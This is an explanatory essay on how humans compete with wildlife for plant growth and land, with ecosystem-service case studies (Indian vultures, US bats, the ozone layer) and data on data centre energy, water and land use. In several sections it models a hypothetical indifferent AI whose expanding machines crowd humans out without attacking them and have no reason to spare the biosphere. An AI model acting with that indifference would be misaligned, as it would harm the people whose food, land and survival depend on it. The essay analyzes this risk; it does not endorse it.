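# Competition for Food and Land, Dependence on the Biosphere, and Why AI Differs from Humans in Both

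## How humans and wild animals compete for food and land

Humans and wild land animals depend on the same food supply, the yearly growth of plants. Plants use energy from sunlight to make sugars from carbon dioxide and water. They burn some of those sugars to stay alive. The rest becomes new leaves, wood, roots and seeds, and this growth is called net primary production. Nearly every animal depends on it, either directly by eating plants or indirectly by eating other animals. Land area, water, sunlight and soil limit the total, so plants that people harvest or feed to livestock are not available to wild animals.

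The food supply shrinks sharply between plants and large animals. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* describes a woodland where mammals could eat only about an eighth of the plant matter above ground. There were 754 tonnes of this edible matter for each tonne of plant-eating mammals, and 27 tonnes of plant-eating mammals for each tonne of predators. A forest has to be large and productive to support even a few wolves, and a cut in plant growth affects them too.

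### How much humans take

Farms now cover 44 percent of the world's habitable land (land that is neither under ice nor barren), according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). That is 48 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United States. A thousand years ago, farms covered about 4 million square kilometres. Pasture and animal feed crops take up 80 percent of today's farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17 percent of the world's calories and 38 percent of its protein.

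The area totals come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which does not record what cropland is used for. The article takes that breakdown from a 2018 review by Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek, covering about 38,700 farms in 119 countries. They estimate that half of cropland grows food for people, 38 percent grows feed, and 12 percent grows fuels, fibres and other goods. Pasture area is the least certain figure because it is hard to tell where grazing stops on open range, and estimates of farmed land differ mostly for that reason.

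Area is a crude measure of what other animals lose, because a hectare of thin scrub and a hectare of irrigated rice count the same. Ecologists therefore also estimate the human appropriation of net primary production. It adds up two losses. Some growth never happens, because people have replaced the original vegetation with something less productive, such as a road, or a pasture where a forest stood. Other growth does happen, and people then harvest it, graze their animals on it or destroy it while harvesting. Subtracting both gives what stays in the ecosystem for everything else:

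growth left for other species = potential growth − growth lost to conversion − growth harvested

Potential growth is what the land would produce today without human use. Researchers can't observe this on a farmed continent, so they estimate it with a computer model of vegetation. The harvest figures come mostly from FAO statistics.

Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, estimated the total human take at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Much of the same team then applied the method to earlier years in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013). They found that the take rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tonnes a year between 1910 and 2005, or from 13 to 25 percent of potential plant growth. Farming accounted for 84 to 86 percent of the take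 throughout. The finding is fairly robust, because the increase ranges only from 99 to 129 percent under their low and high assumptions about harvests, erosion and deforestation.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the take at 11.7 billion tonnes for 2020, or 19 percent of potential growth. This is lower than the earlier estimate of 25 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because their methods differ. The newer study assumes, for instance, that cattle eat less than earlier studies supposed. *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns* (2022), which covers 1910 to 2010, reports that growth in the take slowed. More intensive land use became the main driver of the take in all vegetation zones, including the tropics, while changes in the area used became less important everywhere except in the tropics.

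The table shows Matej and colleagues' 2020 figures by type of land, in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. The wilderness row and both percentage columns are calculated from their totals.

| Type of land | Area (million km²) | Potential growth | Human take | Take as share of potential | Share of total take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 68% | 50% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 15% | 29% |
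| Forestry | 19.9 | 14.5 | 1.6 | 11% | 14% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 83% | 6% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 15.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The grazing area is much larger here than in the FAO count because it includes open woodland where animals may graze. Fertiliser and irrigation make plants on the world's cropland grow about a tenth more than wild vegetation would on the same ground, but people remove so much that less than a third of the potential growth remains for anything else.

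### What has become of the wild animals

The result is visible in the combined weight of the world's living mammals, about 1.1 billion tonnes. Humans make up 36 percent of it, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent (2 percent on land and 3 percent in the sea). These shares come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which draws on a 2023 study led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. An earlier census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) gave similar results.

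Researchers estimate the total weight of mammals by multiplying head counts by average body weights. This is easy for people and cattle. For wild land mammals, population reports cover only about 6 percent of species, though these account for most of the weight, and a statistical model estimates the rest. Critics led by Santini instead scaled up local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for 158 species alone, compared with the roughly 22 million that Greenspoon's team gives for all wild land mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten species made up about 85 percent of the 55 million tonnes, and that Santini's method implies populations far larger than specialists accept. Even with the higher figure, wild mammals would make up only about 8 percent of the weight of all mammals.

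In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon also led that study, puts wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes today. Estimates for earlier periods are less certain. A common one puts wild land mammals at 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that this figure rests on one researcher's choice of reasonable inputs, and that most people who repeat it ignore the uncertainty. If the true figure was higher, wild land mammals have declined even more than this estimate implies.

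Humans take a fifth to a quarter of potential plant growth, yet wild mammals have lost about 85 percent of their total weight over those 100,000 years. The gap is partly due to location, since humans take the most from the best soils, and in some regions they take 60 to 100 percent, as *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* notes from the work of Haberl and colleagues. It is also partly due to quality, since much of the growth that people leave behind is wood.

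Lost plant growth can't explain the rest of the gap, and killing is the obvious candidate. Land mammals had already fallen from 120 to 90 million tonnes by 10,000 years ago, before farming could have diverted much plant growth. The losses since 1850 also suggest killing. About 150 of the 200 million tonnes of wild mammals were in the sea then, and marine mammals have since declined by about 70 percent. That loss of some 105 million tonnes is three-quarters of the total decline in wild mammals since 1850, and competition for farmland played no part in it. Milo (2025) attributes the decline in the movement of marine animals to industrial fishing and whaling.

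People have put pressure on wild animals in two ways that are easy to confuse. They ate or otherwise used some animals, and they ate the food of others. An agent could exert the second kind of pressure without ever touching the animals, and ecologists have a standard model of how that works.

### A model of two competitors

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the model separately in the 1920s and early 1930s. It follows two populations that never attack each other and only draw on the same supplies. For the first population the equation is

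dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is how fast population 1 grows or shrinks. r₁ is population 1's growth rate when it is small and has no rival. K₁ is its carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain with no rival present. The competition coefficient, a₁₂, is the number of members of population 1 that would use as much of the shared food or land as one member of population 2. If population 1 is hares, population 2 is sheep, and one sheep eats as much grass as six hares, then a₁₂ is 6. Population 2 has the same equation with the subscripts swapped.

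The term in brackets is the share of K₁ that is still unused. When N₁ + a₁₂N₂ equals K₁, the term is zero and the population stops growing. When the sum exceeds K₁, the population shrinks.

Now suppose that the rival arrived long ago and has filled its own carrying capacity, so that N₂ = K₂, and that only a handful of population 1 are present, so that N₁ is close to zero. The bracket becomes 1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁. The handful will increase only if this is positive, which means

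a₁₂K₂ < K₁

In words, population 1 can persist beside an established rival if the rival, at its full numbers, takes up less room than population 1 needs for itself. The growth rate r₁ does not appear in the condition, so breeding faster changes only how quickly the populations reach the outcome.

The same argument for population 2 gives the condition a₂₁K₁ < K₂. If both conditions hold, the two populations coexist, each below the level it would reach alone. If only one holds, the population that meets it drives the other out. If neither holds, whichever population became abundant first persists and keeps the other out.

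Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, described the classic test in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew single-celled animals of the genus *Paramecium* in small tubes and gave them a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each multiplied and then levelled off, as the model predicts. Together, both increased at first, but *P. caudatum* then dwindled until only *P. aurelia* remained. Neither species preys on the other, so *P. caudatum* died out because they shared the same food. When Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, both survived at reduced numbers. *P. bursaria* fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube and *P. caudatum* on bacteria in the water above, so each left some food for the other.

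The model can also describe people living beside a powerful AI that runs its own mines, factories and power stations. People are then population 1, and the AI's machines are population 2. Machines don't eat, so humans and machines overlap in their needs even less than *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* do. That offers people only limited reassurance, because Gause fixed the ration and so capped both populations. Under the condition a₁₂K₂ < K₁, a small a₁₂ helps only if K₂ is not too large.

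Suppose, for example, that the Earth can support 10 billion people (K₁) and that each machine displaces only one hundredth of a person (a₁₂ = 0.01). Suppose also that people use nothing the machines need, so the machines always reach their own carrying capacity (K₂).

If the ceiling is ten billion machines, they take up the room of 100 million people, and 9.9 billion people remain. If it is two trillion, they take up the room of 20 billion people, twice the room available, and the human population falls towards zero even though nobody attacks anyone. The threshold is one trillion machines. If r₁ is 2 percent a year and the two trillion machines appear at once, a population of 10 billion at first shrinks by 4 percent a year. The rate of decline then slows towards 2 percent, at which the population halves about every 35 years.

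The overlap per machine, a₁₂, is the same in both cases, and only the ceiling on the number of machines, K₂, differs. Ten billion machines is safe, at a hundredth of the border, but fewer than seven doublings would reach it. Counting whole data centres instead of single chips doesn't change the result, because a₁₂ rises and K₂ falls by the same factor, so their product is unchanged. Small overlap protects the weaker side only while the rival's numbers stay limited, so it matters a great deal whether machine demand would level off. The number of machines would stop mattering only if a₁₂ were exactly zero, and even machines that need no food take up land.

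### Where the model falls short

The coefficients in the equation are constant, but in reality they change over time. Krausmann and colleagues calculate that the plant growth taken per person fell from 3.9 tonnes of carbon a year in 1910 to 2.3 tonnes in 2005, mostly because crop yields rose. In the model's terms, each human came to displace about 40 percent less wildlife. But the human population nearly quadrupled over the same years, so the total take still doubled. The invented example followed the same pattern, although in the real case the overlap was never small.

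Carrying capacity also changes over time. Humans and livestock have gained more mass than wild animals have lost. All land mammals together weighed about 250 million tonnes in 1850, and mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion, according to Our World in Data. Fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crop varieties brought in energy that no wild population could use. This can help the weaker side, because a rival with its own sources of energy can grow without taking an equal amount from its neighbours. But it can also harm the weaker side, because the rival escapes the limits on its neighbours' growth, and its carrying capacity, K₂, can rise far above what a shared food supply would allow.

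The equation also treats the environment as uniform, like a well-stirred tube. Real land varies, and many wild animals survive in places that the stronger competitor does not want. The 47 million square kilometres of wilderness in the table are largely tundra, desert and remote forest.

Finally, the equation leaves out both killing and restraint. Humans have hunted some species to extinction and set aside parks to protect others. An indifferent AI, meaning one that gives human survival no weight for or against, might stop growing for its own reasons, but not for the sake of the people it was crowding. Leaving out restraint therefore makes the equation a better fit for such an AI than for humans.

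### Which harms come from eating

An agent that does not eat would not exert most of the pressure in the table. Cropland and grazing land account for 80 percent of the plant growth that humans take. Poore and Nemecek assign 12 percent of cropland and 13 percent of grazing land to fuels, fibres, leather and other goods rather than food. Applying those shares of area to plant growth gives a rough estimate that food accounts for about 70 percent of the total.

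Livestock belong under the same heading. Together with the world's pets, they weigh about 650 million tonnes, and nearly all of that is animals that people breed, confine and slaughter, mostly for food. Hunting for food belongs here too. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. That is more than half of the 2 million tonnes of mammals that an earlier estimate gave for the region's forests in 2000. The comparison is loose, since the meat includes a few birds and reptiles and the forests have shrunk since 2000, but hunting on that scale is unlikely to be sustainable for the larger species. Whaling fits less well, because whalers wanted oil for lamps and lubrication as well as meat, and an agent that doesn't eat can also have a use for oil.

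There is some direct evidence that replacing working animals with machines reduces the demand for plant growth. Krausmann and colleagues report that before 1950, draft animals in Austria needed 15 to 20 percent of the country's farmland and harvested plant matter for feed. After tractors replaced them, the land was used for other crops, and in some parts of the world it returned to forest. Coal and oil similarly replaced firewood, and the wood harvest per person fell. But the fuel for these machines had to be extracted from the ground, and burning it polluted the air, so part of the pressure on living things changed form.

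Humans take less plant growth for other uses than for food, but those uses are the ones an AI with its own industry could repeat. Forestry makes up 14 percent of the human take and built-up land 6 percent. These figures leave out harms that don't involve taking plant growth and don't depend on a need for food. *The trophic distribution of biomass in ecosystems with co-occurring wildlife and livestock* lists three such harms, climate change, pollution and the spread of non-native species, alongside farming and hunting as ways people disturb food webs.

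An agent that does not eat may still have a use for plant growth, mainly because plants are also fuel. Krausmann and colleagues projected that if past gains in efficiency continued, the share of potential plant growth that humans take would rise only to between 27 and 29 percent by 2050. Adding a very large programme of energy crops and wood fuel raised the projection to 44 percent, and none of the extra harvest would be food. An agent seeking energy could want that harvest as much as humans do, unless it had a better use for the same sunlight and land.

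## How dependence on ecosystems makes humans both take and spare

People have to grow food, fibre and timber somewhere, and that need drives most of the pressure on other species' food supply. The same need gives people a selfish reason to hold back, because they may lose the benefits of an ecosystem they destroy. Crops depend on insects for pollination and on soil organisms for fertile ground, and towns depend on forests and wetlands to hold and clean their water. Ecologists use the term "ecosystem services" for these benefits, which people get from working ecosystems without producing them themselves.

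The reason to take is usually stronger than the reason to spare. A harvest goes to the person who gathers it, within the year, while the damage often comes later and falls on many people. Self-interest alone will stop someone from causing damage only if

p × s × C > g

Here g is what the person gains by going ahead, C is the total cost to everyone (with later costs discounted), s is the share of that cost that falls on the person, and p is how likely the person thinks the damage is. Suppose a farmer gains $100 by draining a pond, and a thousand people, including the farmer, together lose $10,000 because the pond supported the insects that pollinated their crops. The farmer's share of the loss is $10, so the farmer drains the pond even if certain that the loss will follow.

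### Vultures in India

Vultures used to clear away much of India's dead livestock. A flock can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and the birds' stomach acid kills most of the bacteria in the meat. In the early 1990s a patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired, and from 1994 farmers gave cheap generic versions to their cattle. The drug does not harm cattle or people, but vultures that fed on treated carcasses died of kidney failure within weeks. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, but their number fell by over 95 percent in the second half of the 1990s.

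Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated what this did to human health. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so the two economists used maps of the birds' natural range. They sorted districts into thirds by how far they overlapped with that range, and compared the upper two thirds with the lowest third:

effect = (change in death rate where vultures were common) − (change in death rate where they were rare)

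The subtraction removes anything that changed death rates equally everywhere, such as a national health programme. It gives the right answer only if death rates in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same course, as they did between 1988 and 1993.

From 2000 to 2005, the vulture districts had 0.48 more deaths per 1,000 people each year than they otherwise would have, equal to 4.7 percent of the national death rate. Frank and Sudarshan put the total at 104,386 additional deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. (Applying the rate to the whole sample would give about 206,000, so the published figure presumably counts only people in the vulture districts.) They value the loss at $69.4 billion a year, based on what people in India would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death.

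Rotting meat and the animals that came to eat it probably caused the rise in deaths. Without vultures, carcasses lay in the open or ended up in rivers, and dogs and rats fed on them. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled relative to districts with few vultures. In the main comparison, death rates also rose more where livestock were plentiful. The evidence on dogs is weaker, because India began counting strays systematically only in 2012.

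The estimated size of the effect depends on the statistical method and the sample. Frank and Sudarshan estimate 0.48 deaths per 1,000 when they allow for separate trends in each Indian state, and 1.26 when they don't. When they keep the state trends but widen the sample from 153 to 324 districts, the estimate drops to between 0.16 and 0.26, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for towns stays at about 0.6 and can still be distinguished from zero, so the harm in towns is better established than the total for the country.

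Self-interest could not have saved the vultures in the 1990s, because researchers did not identify diclofenac as the cause of their deaths until 2004. Until then p was close to zero. India banned the drug for animals two years later, but surveys up to 2018 found that farmers still used it widely, often by buying doses meant for people. The government has since banned several other painkillers that kill vultures, but undercover checks still find the banned drugs in pharmacies, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500000 people dying* (2024).

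Once the cause was known, the obstacle was the farmer's own share of the cost, s. The main alternative drug costs about the same but takes about four hours to work instead of 15 minutes. A farmer who switches accepts that delay, and almost all the benefit goes to other people.

The country as a whole had a far stronger reason to act. Frank and Sudarshan calculate that incinerators for 30 million dead cows a year would cost about $768 million, roughly a ninetieth of the harm they estimate. Yet a 2020 government report found that very few cities had any. One incinerator in Delhi had gone unused for years because nobody brought carcasses to it.

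### Bats in the United States

Bats eat insects that damage crops. Since 2006, a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome has killed bats in large numbers across North America. *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (Frank, 2024) compared US counties the disease had reached with counties it had not. Farmers in the affected counties used 31.1 percent more insecticide, and infant mortality there rose by 7.9 percent. The New York Times' *New Research Links Infant Mortality to Crashing Bat Populations* (2024) gives Frank's total as 1,334 additional infant deaths in 245 counties between 2006 and 2017.

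Insecticide did not fully replace the bats. Farmers planted as much land as before, but Frank found that their crop revenue fell by nearly 29 percent, probably because the quality of the crops declined. He puts the losses to farming communities at $26.9 billion over the period. The disease affects only 11 of about 50 US bat species, as EPIC's *Bat die-off led to more insecticide use and more infant deaths* points out, so bats as a whole must be worth more to farmers than that. (EPIC is an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.)

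The infant deaths are the most disputed part of the study. Frank estimates that 1 percent more insecticide raises infant mortality by 0.25 percent, which matches the ratio of the 7.9 percent rise in infant mortality to the 31.1 percent rise in insecticide use. Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, object that he never directly tested whether more infants died where farmers sprayed more. These critics, several of whom work on pesticide safety at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, point out that the margin of error for infant deaths includes zero in most years, and that the result is statistically significant only when Frank groups the years in pairs. Infant mortality also fell between the fourth and fifth years after the disease arrived, while insecticide use kept rising.

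They also point to the number of bats lost. After the disease arrived in a county, infant mortality rose by 0.54 deaths per 1,000 on average. But when Frank used estimates of how many bats had died, a loss of 100,000 bats, typical for a county, went with an increase of only 0.007. Frank urged caution about that check because the bat surveys were not designed to represent whole counties. In the study's favour, Eli Fenichel of Yale told the New York Times that Frank had tried both simple and advanced statistical methods and that they all led to the same conclusion.

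The evidence that insecticide use increased is more convincing than the evidence on infant deaths, although the critics also doubt that the arrival of the disease is a good measure of how many bats died. If Frank is right about both, the farmers' dependence on pest control led them to spray more, and some of other people's infants died as a result. For each farmer, buying insecticide was quicker than saving bats and did not require the neighbours to cooperate. Nineteen years after the disease appeared, *White-Nose Syndrome and Bat Health*, a 2025 review by the US Geological Survey, described a new focus on managing the disease to reverse the declines. By then, affected populations of at least three bat species had fallen by more than 90 percent.

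A good substitute for an animal's help can remove most of the reason to spare the animal. López-Hoffman, Wiederholt and colleagues (2014), in *Market Forces and Technological Substitutes Cause Fluctuations*, estimated what Mexican free-tailed bats were worth to cotton growers in the south-western United States. Between 1990 and 2008 the value fell by 79 percent, from about $24 million a year to $5 million. The main causes were a decline in cotton prices and planting, and a new cotton variety, genetically engineered to make its own insecticide, that reduced farmers' need for the bats.

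### The ozone layer

Governments acted much sooner to protect the ozone layer. Ozone forms from the oxygen that plants and algae release, so the layer is partly a product of the biosphere, which is all living things on Earth and the cycles of air, water and nutrients they keep running. The layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

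Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Later amendments turned the cut into an almost complete ban, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Every term in the inequality favoured restraint. Governments understood the danger well enough to take p seriously. The cost C included cancer among their own citizens, and s was large for a big country. A US government analysis at the time found that the country would gain far more than it paid even if it acted alone. The gain from continuing, g, was modest because manufacturers could develop substitutes. A few companies made most CFCs, so governments could enforce the limits far more easily than India could police millions of cattle owners.

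Human health was reason enough to sign the treaty, but it also protected wild plants and animals from ultraviolet light because they live under the same ozone layer. A stronger party's dependence on its environment can therefore protect others, but only where they need the same conditions.

### Why human welfare rose while ecosystems declined

If people depend on ecosystems, then damage to ecosystems should make people worse off. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international review published in 2005, found that about 60 percent of the services it examined were declining. Yet average human welfare had risen for decades. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010), in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*, tested four possible explanations:

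- The usual measures of welfare are wrong, and people are really worse off.
- Welfare depends mainly on food, and food production has grown while other services declined.
- Technology has made people less dependent on ecosystems.
- The harm is real but has not arrived yet.

*Researchers analyze 'the environmentalist's paradox'* (2010) reports that the researchers rejected measurement error as an explanation for the gains. Their main measure was the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, and people have made real progress on all three. They found some support for each of the other explanations, but concluded that technology had reduced people's dependence on ecosystems only to a limited extent and in some places.

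If food explains why people became better off, then they gained by taking from ecosystems. Turning a forest into a field removes several ecosystem services but increases food production, which matters most to a hungry population. Self-interest then gives people little reason to stop clearing land until the loss of the other services begins to reduce the harvest.

Technology has a more lasting effect, because it weakens the reason to spare ecosystems even where damage is severe. Fertiliser can make up for poorer soil for a time, and water treatment can replace some of a wetland's functions. The University of Montpellier's *The Disaster That's a Long Time Coming* describes the replacement of natural services by fossil fuels and new technology as the most widely accepted explanation today. The engineered cotton is a small example of this. An agent that could replace every service it used would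 have no selfish reason to protect any of them.

Delay is the least comforting explanation. Farmers can draw on groundwater or deep soil for generations before their yields fall. C may be very large during that time, but it hardly affects anyone's decisions because the people causing the damage do not expect it to harm them.

Averages can also hide losses. Life expectancy in India continued to rise during the vulture collapse because other improvements outweighed the additional deaths. The paradox is therefore compatible with the loss of vultures having caused many deaths.

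### Whether ecological breakdown could end humanity

The strongest selfish reason to protect ecosystems would be that humans could die out without them. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, concludes that nobody knows whether ecological damage could cause human extinction. He finds no comprehensive scientific assessment, only individual judgements that differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The science writer Mark Lynas argued that warming of five or six degrees or more could drive humans extinct.

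Kemp finds Lynas more persuasive because he relies on the geological record, in which climate changes accompanied past mass extinctions. He objects that Ord mainly shows that some of the Earth would stay habitable. People could still die out if war, disease and failing harvests came together, and Kemp considers such a combination the most likely route to extinction. The Mayan city of Caracol, for example, came through one drought with little trouble but collapsed during a similar drought at a time of war and inequality.

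Kemp thinks human activity is unlikely to destroy the whole biosphere. The only route he considers even semi-plausible is a runaway greenhouse effect that evaporates the oceans, and in 2009 the UN's climate panel gave that virtually no chance. Humans would thus make the planet unlivable for themselves long before they wiped out all other life.

This dependence limits the damage humans do, even when they don't plan ahead. If people ruin their farmland, fewer people can live on it, and their pressure on other species falls. In the model of two competitors, the damage lowers the stronger side's own carrying capacity. Wild animals may suffer badly before that happens.

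People can still fail to hold back despite the warning, as climate change shows. Kemp reports that the richest tenth of the world's people produced 52 percent of the greenhouse gases emitted between 1990 and 2015, while the harm falls on everyone. He also argues that cutting emissions would pay for itself through better health, since by one estimate pollution from fossil fuels caused about 10 million deaths in 2012. If he is right, humanity as a whole has a selfish reason to cut emissions faster. He blames the delay mainly on the fossil-fuel industry, for which g is very large.

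Restraint is weak in these cases partly because humanity does not decide as one agent. A single ruler of the whole Earth who needed clean air and fertile soil would suffer all the harm from damaging them, so s would be 1. Such a ruler should spare more than humans do, if it could foresee the damage. An indifferent AI in sole control might also have s equal to 1, but if it needed nothing from the biosphere, C would be zero and the condition for restraint would still fail.

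### Why self-interest protects functions rather than species

Even perfect self-interest would not protect every species. What people need from nature is work, such as pollination or the disposal of dead animals, and it makes no difference to them which species do it. The total can be written as

F = e₁n₁ + e₂n₂ + e₃n₃ + …

where n is the number of individuals of each species and e is how much useful work one individual does. Self-interest requires only that F stay above the amount people need. If one common bee can pollinate all the crops, a rare bee that visits them now and then adds almost nothing, and its extinction costs farmers almost nothing.

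Farming already relies on few species. Wheat, rice and maize supply more than two-fifths of the world's calories, and beekeepers use one species, the western honeybee, to pollinate crops in much of the world. A plantation of one tree species can provide timber and hold soil on a slope while supporting far fewer animals than the forest it replaced. People could keep their food, wood and water secure in such a landscape while many of the original species disappeared.

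The vultures show that a species can also survive after its ecological function has vanished, which ecologists call functional extinction. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that 40 million vultures could eat 10.4 billion kilograms of meat a year, the weight of some 27 million cows. A few thousand birds remain in the wild. At the same rate, 5,000 birds would dispose of about 3,400 cows a year, too few to make a practical difference to sanitation. Keeping the last birds alive in aviaries would save the species but would not restore its role in disposing of carcasses.

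Incinerators could dispose of carcasses in place of vultures. Frank and Sudarshan's figures imply that this would take some 5,500 machines and cost about $25 per carcass. Vultures breed slowly, with each pair laying one or two eggs a year, so a government that cared only about human health could reasonably buy the machines and give up on the birds.

People have a selfish reason to keep more species than seem necessary. Different species cope with different conditions, so if disease strikes the common bee, a rare one may pollinate in its place. People also don't know which species they need. Few would have guessed in 1990 that losing vultures could raise human death rates, and no other scavenger in India was able to replace them. But this reason for keeping species is a form of insurance, so it weakens as knowledge improves and substitutes become cheaper, and it no longer applies to a species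 once people are confident that they can do without it.

### What an agent without this dependence would lack

An agent that did not need ecosystems would not need food, which is the motive for most of what humans take from other species. It would also lack the selfish reason to spare them, but that reason has been weak in humans. People acted on it too late for the vultures, it led farmers to buy insecticide when the bats died, and it has done little so far to slow climate change. Judging by how often each motive has changed what people do, humans would gain more from the agent having no need to take than they would lose from it having no selfish reason to spare.

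That count leaves out how much is at stake. Dependence on the biosphere did lead humans to protect the ozone layer, which no amount of unused farmland could replace. This reason to spare is strongest when damage threatens the survival of the stronger party, whose restraint then benefits everything else that needs the same conditions. In a world run by machines, humans could rely on this protection only if the machines also needed breathable air and a working biosphere, as the scientist James Lovelock believed they would. Otherwise, machines would have no selfish reason to stop short of damage that people could not survive, and the damage would not reduce the machines' numbers as it would reduce a human population.

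## What machines use in place of food, and how far the demand can grow

Computers and robots run on electricity, which can come from sunlight, coal, uranium or any other source of energy. A data centre, a building full of computers that serve users elsewhere, keeps working when a harvest fails. But powering it, cooling it and building its machines use up resources, many of which people also depend on.

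The table sorts the main inputs by who needs them. Humans count as needing an input if most of today's population could not survive without it. Electricity qualifies because cities use it to pump water and treat sewage. Machines count as needing an input if they would stop without it, or if nobody could make new machines without it.

| Input | What machines use it for | What humans use it for | Who needs it |
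|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running chips, motors and cooling, charging robots | Water supply, heating, food storage, hospitals | Both |
| Surroundings cool enough to absorb heat | Keeping chips from overheating | Keeping bodies and crops alive | Both, though machines tolerate more heat |
| Fresh water | Cooling, washing silicon wafers | Drinking, irrigation, sanitation | Both, though some machines can do without |
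| Land | Data centres, factories, mines, power plants | Farms, homes, roads | Both |
| Metals such as iron, copper and lithium | Wiring, motors, batteries, robot bodies | Tractors, pipes, power lines | Both |
| Very pure silicon and helium | Making chips | Electronics and medical scanners | Machines alone |
| Food and fertile soil | Nothing | Eating and farming | Humans alone |
| Breathable air | Little, apart from burning fuel | Breathing | Humans alone |

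The machines' inputs can run short too. Chip factories use helium to cool their equipment and keep out contamination, and no known substitute works as well for the most advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Chipmakers kept producing by using stockpiles and other suppliers, according to a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The full text is in a public file of Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie (2026).

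Machines don't need food, but they use land and water, which humans need to grow it. An agent can therefore deprive people of food without needing any itself.

### Electricity, water and land in 2025 and 2026

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17 percent from 2024. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it.

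Most of this electricity still goes to ordinary computing, such as storing files and streaming video. The IEA expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so they must have used less than a third of the 485 TWh. But their consumption grew by 50 percent in 2025, about three times as fast as consumption by data centres as a whole.

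The IEA has slightly raised its projection for 2030, from about 950 TWh in the report that gave the 2025 figure to about 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about 75 percent of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts (GW), and would reach about 50 GW if their owners finish them. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* compares that to the electricity demand of Great Britain.

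Data centres use little water compared with farming. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that they use up about 560 billion litres a year, including water for the power stations and chip factories that supply them. People worldwide drink about ten times as much, assuming two litres a day each. Farms withdraw about 5,000 times as much, though some of that water flows back into rivers and the ground. Operators can also choose between using more water and using more electricity, because cooling a building by evaporating water takes less power than using a sealed system.

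Data centres also cover little land so far. Nobody keeps a complete record, but Breakthrough Journal's *Why Land Use Is the Dumbest Argument in the Data Center Fight* collected data on 428 existing and planned US sites, which range from a few acres in cities to thousands of acres for the largest AI campuses. If each of the 93 large AI sites covered 10 square kilometres, or about 2,500 acres, together they would take up 930 square kilometres, about one fifty-thousandth of the world's farmland. Mines and power plants would add to this, and a solar plant needs far more land than the computers it powers.

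### Present conflicts over power, water and farmland

These shares are small globally but large in some places, because data centres concentrate their demand. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, will draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, most of them data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW to a grid whose record demand is 85 GW, though many of those projects will never go ahead.

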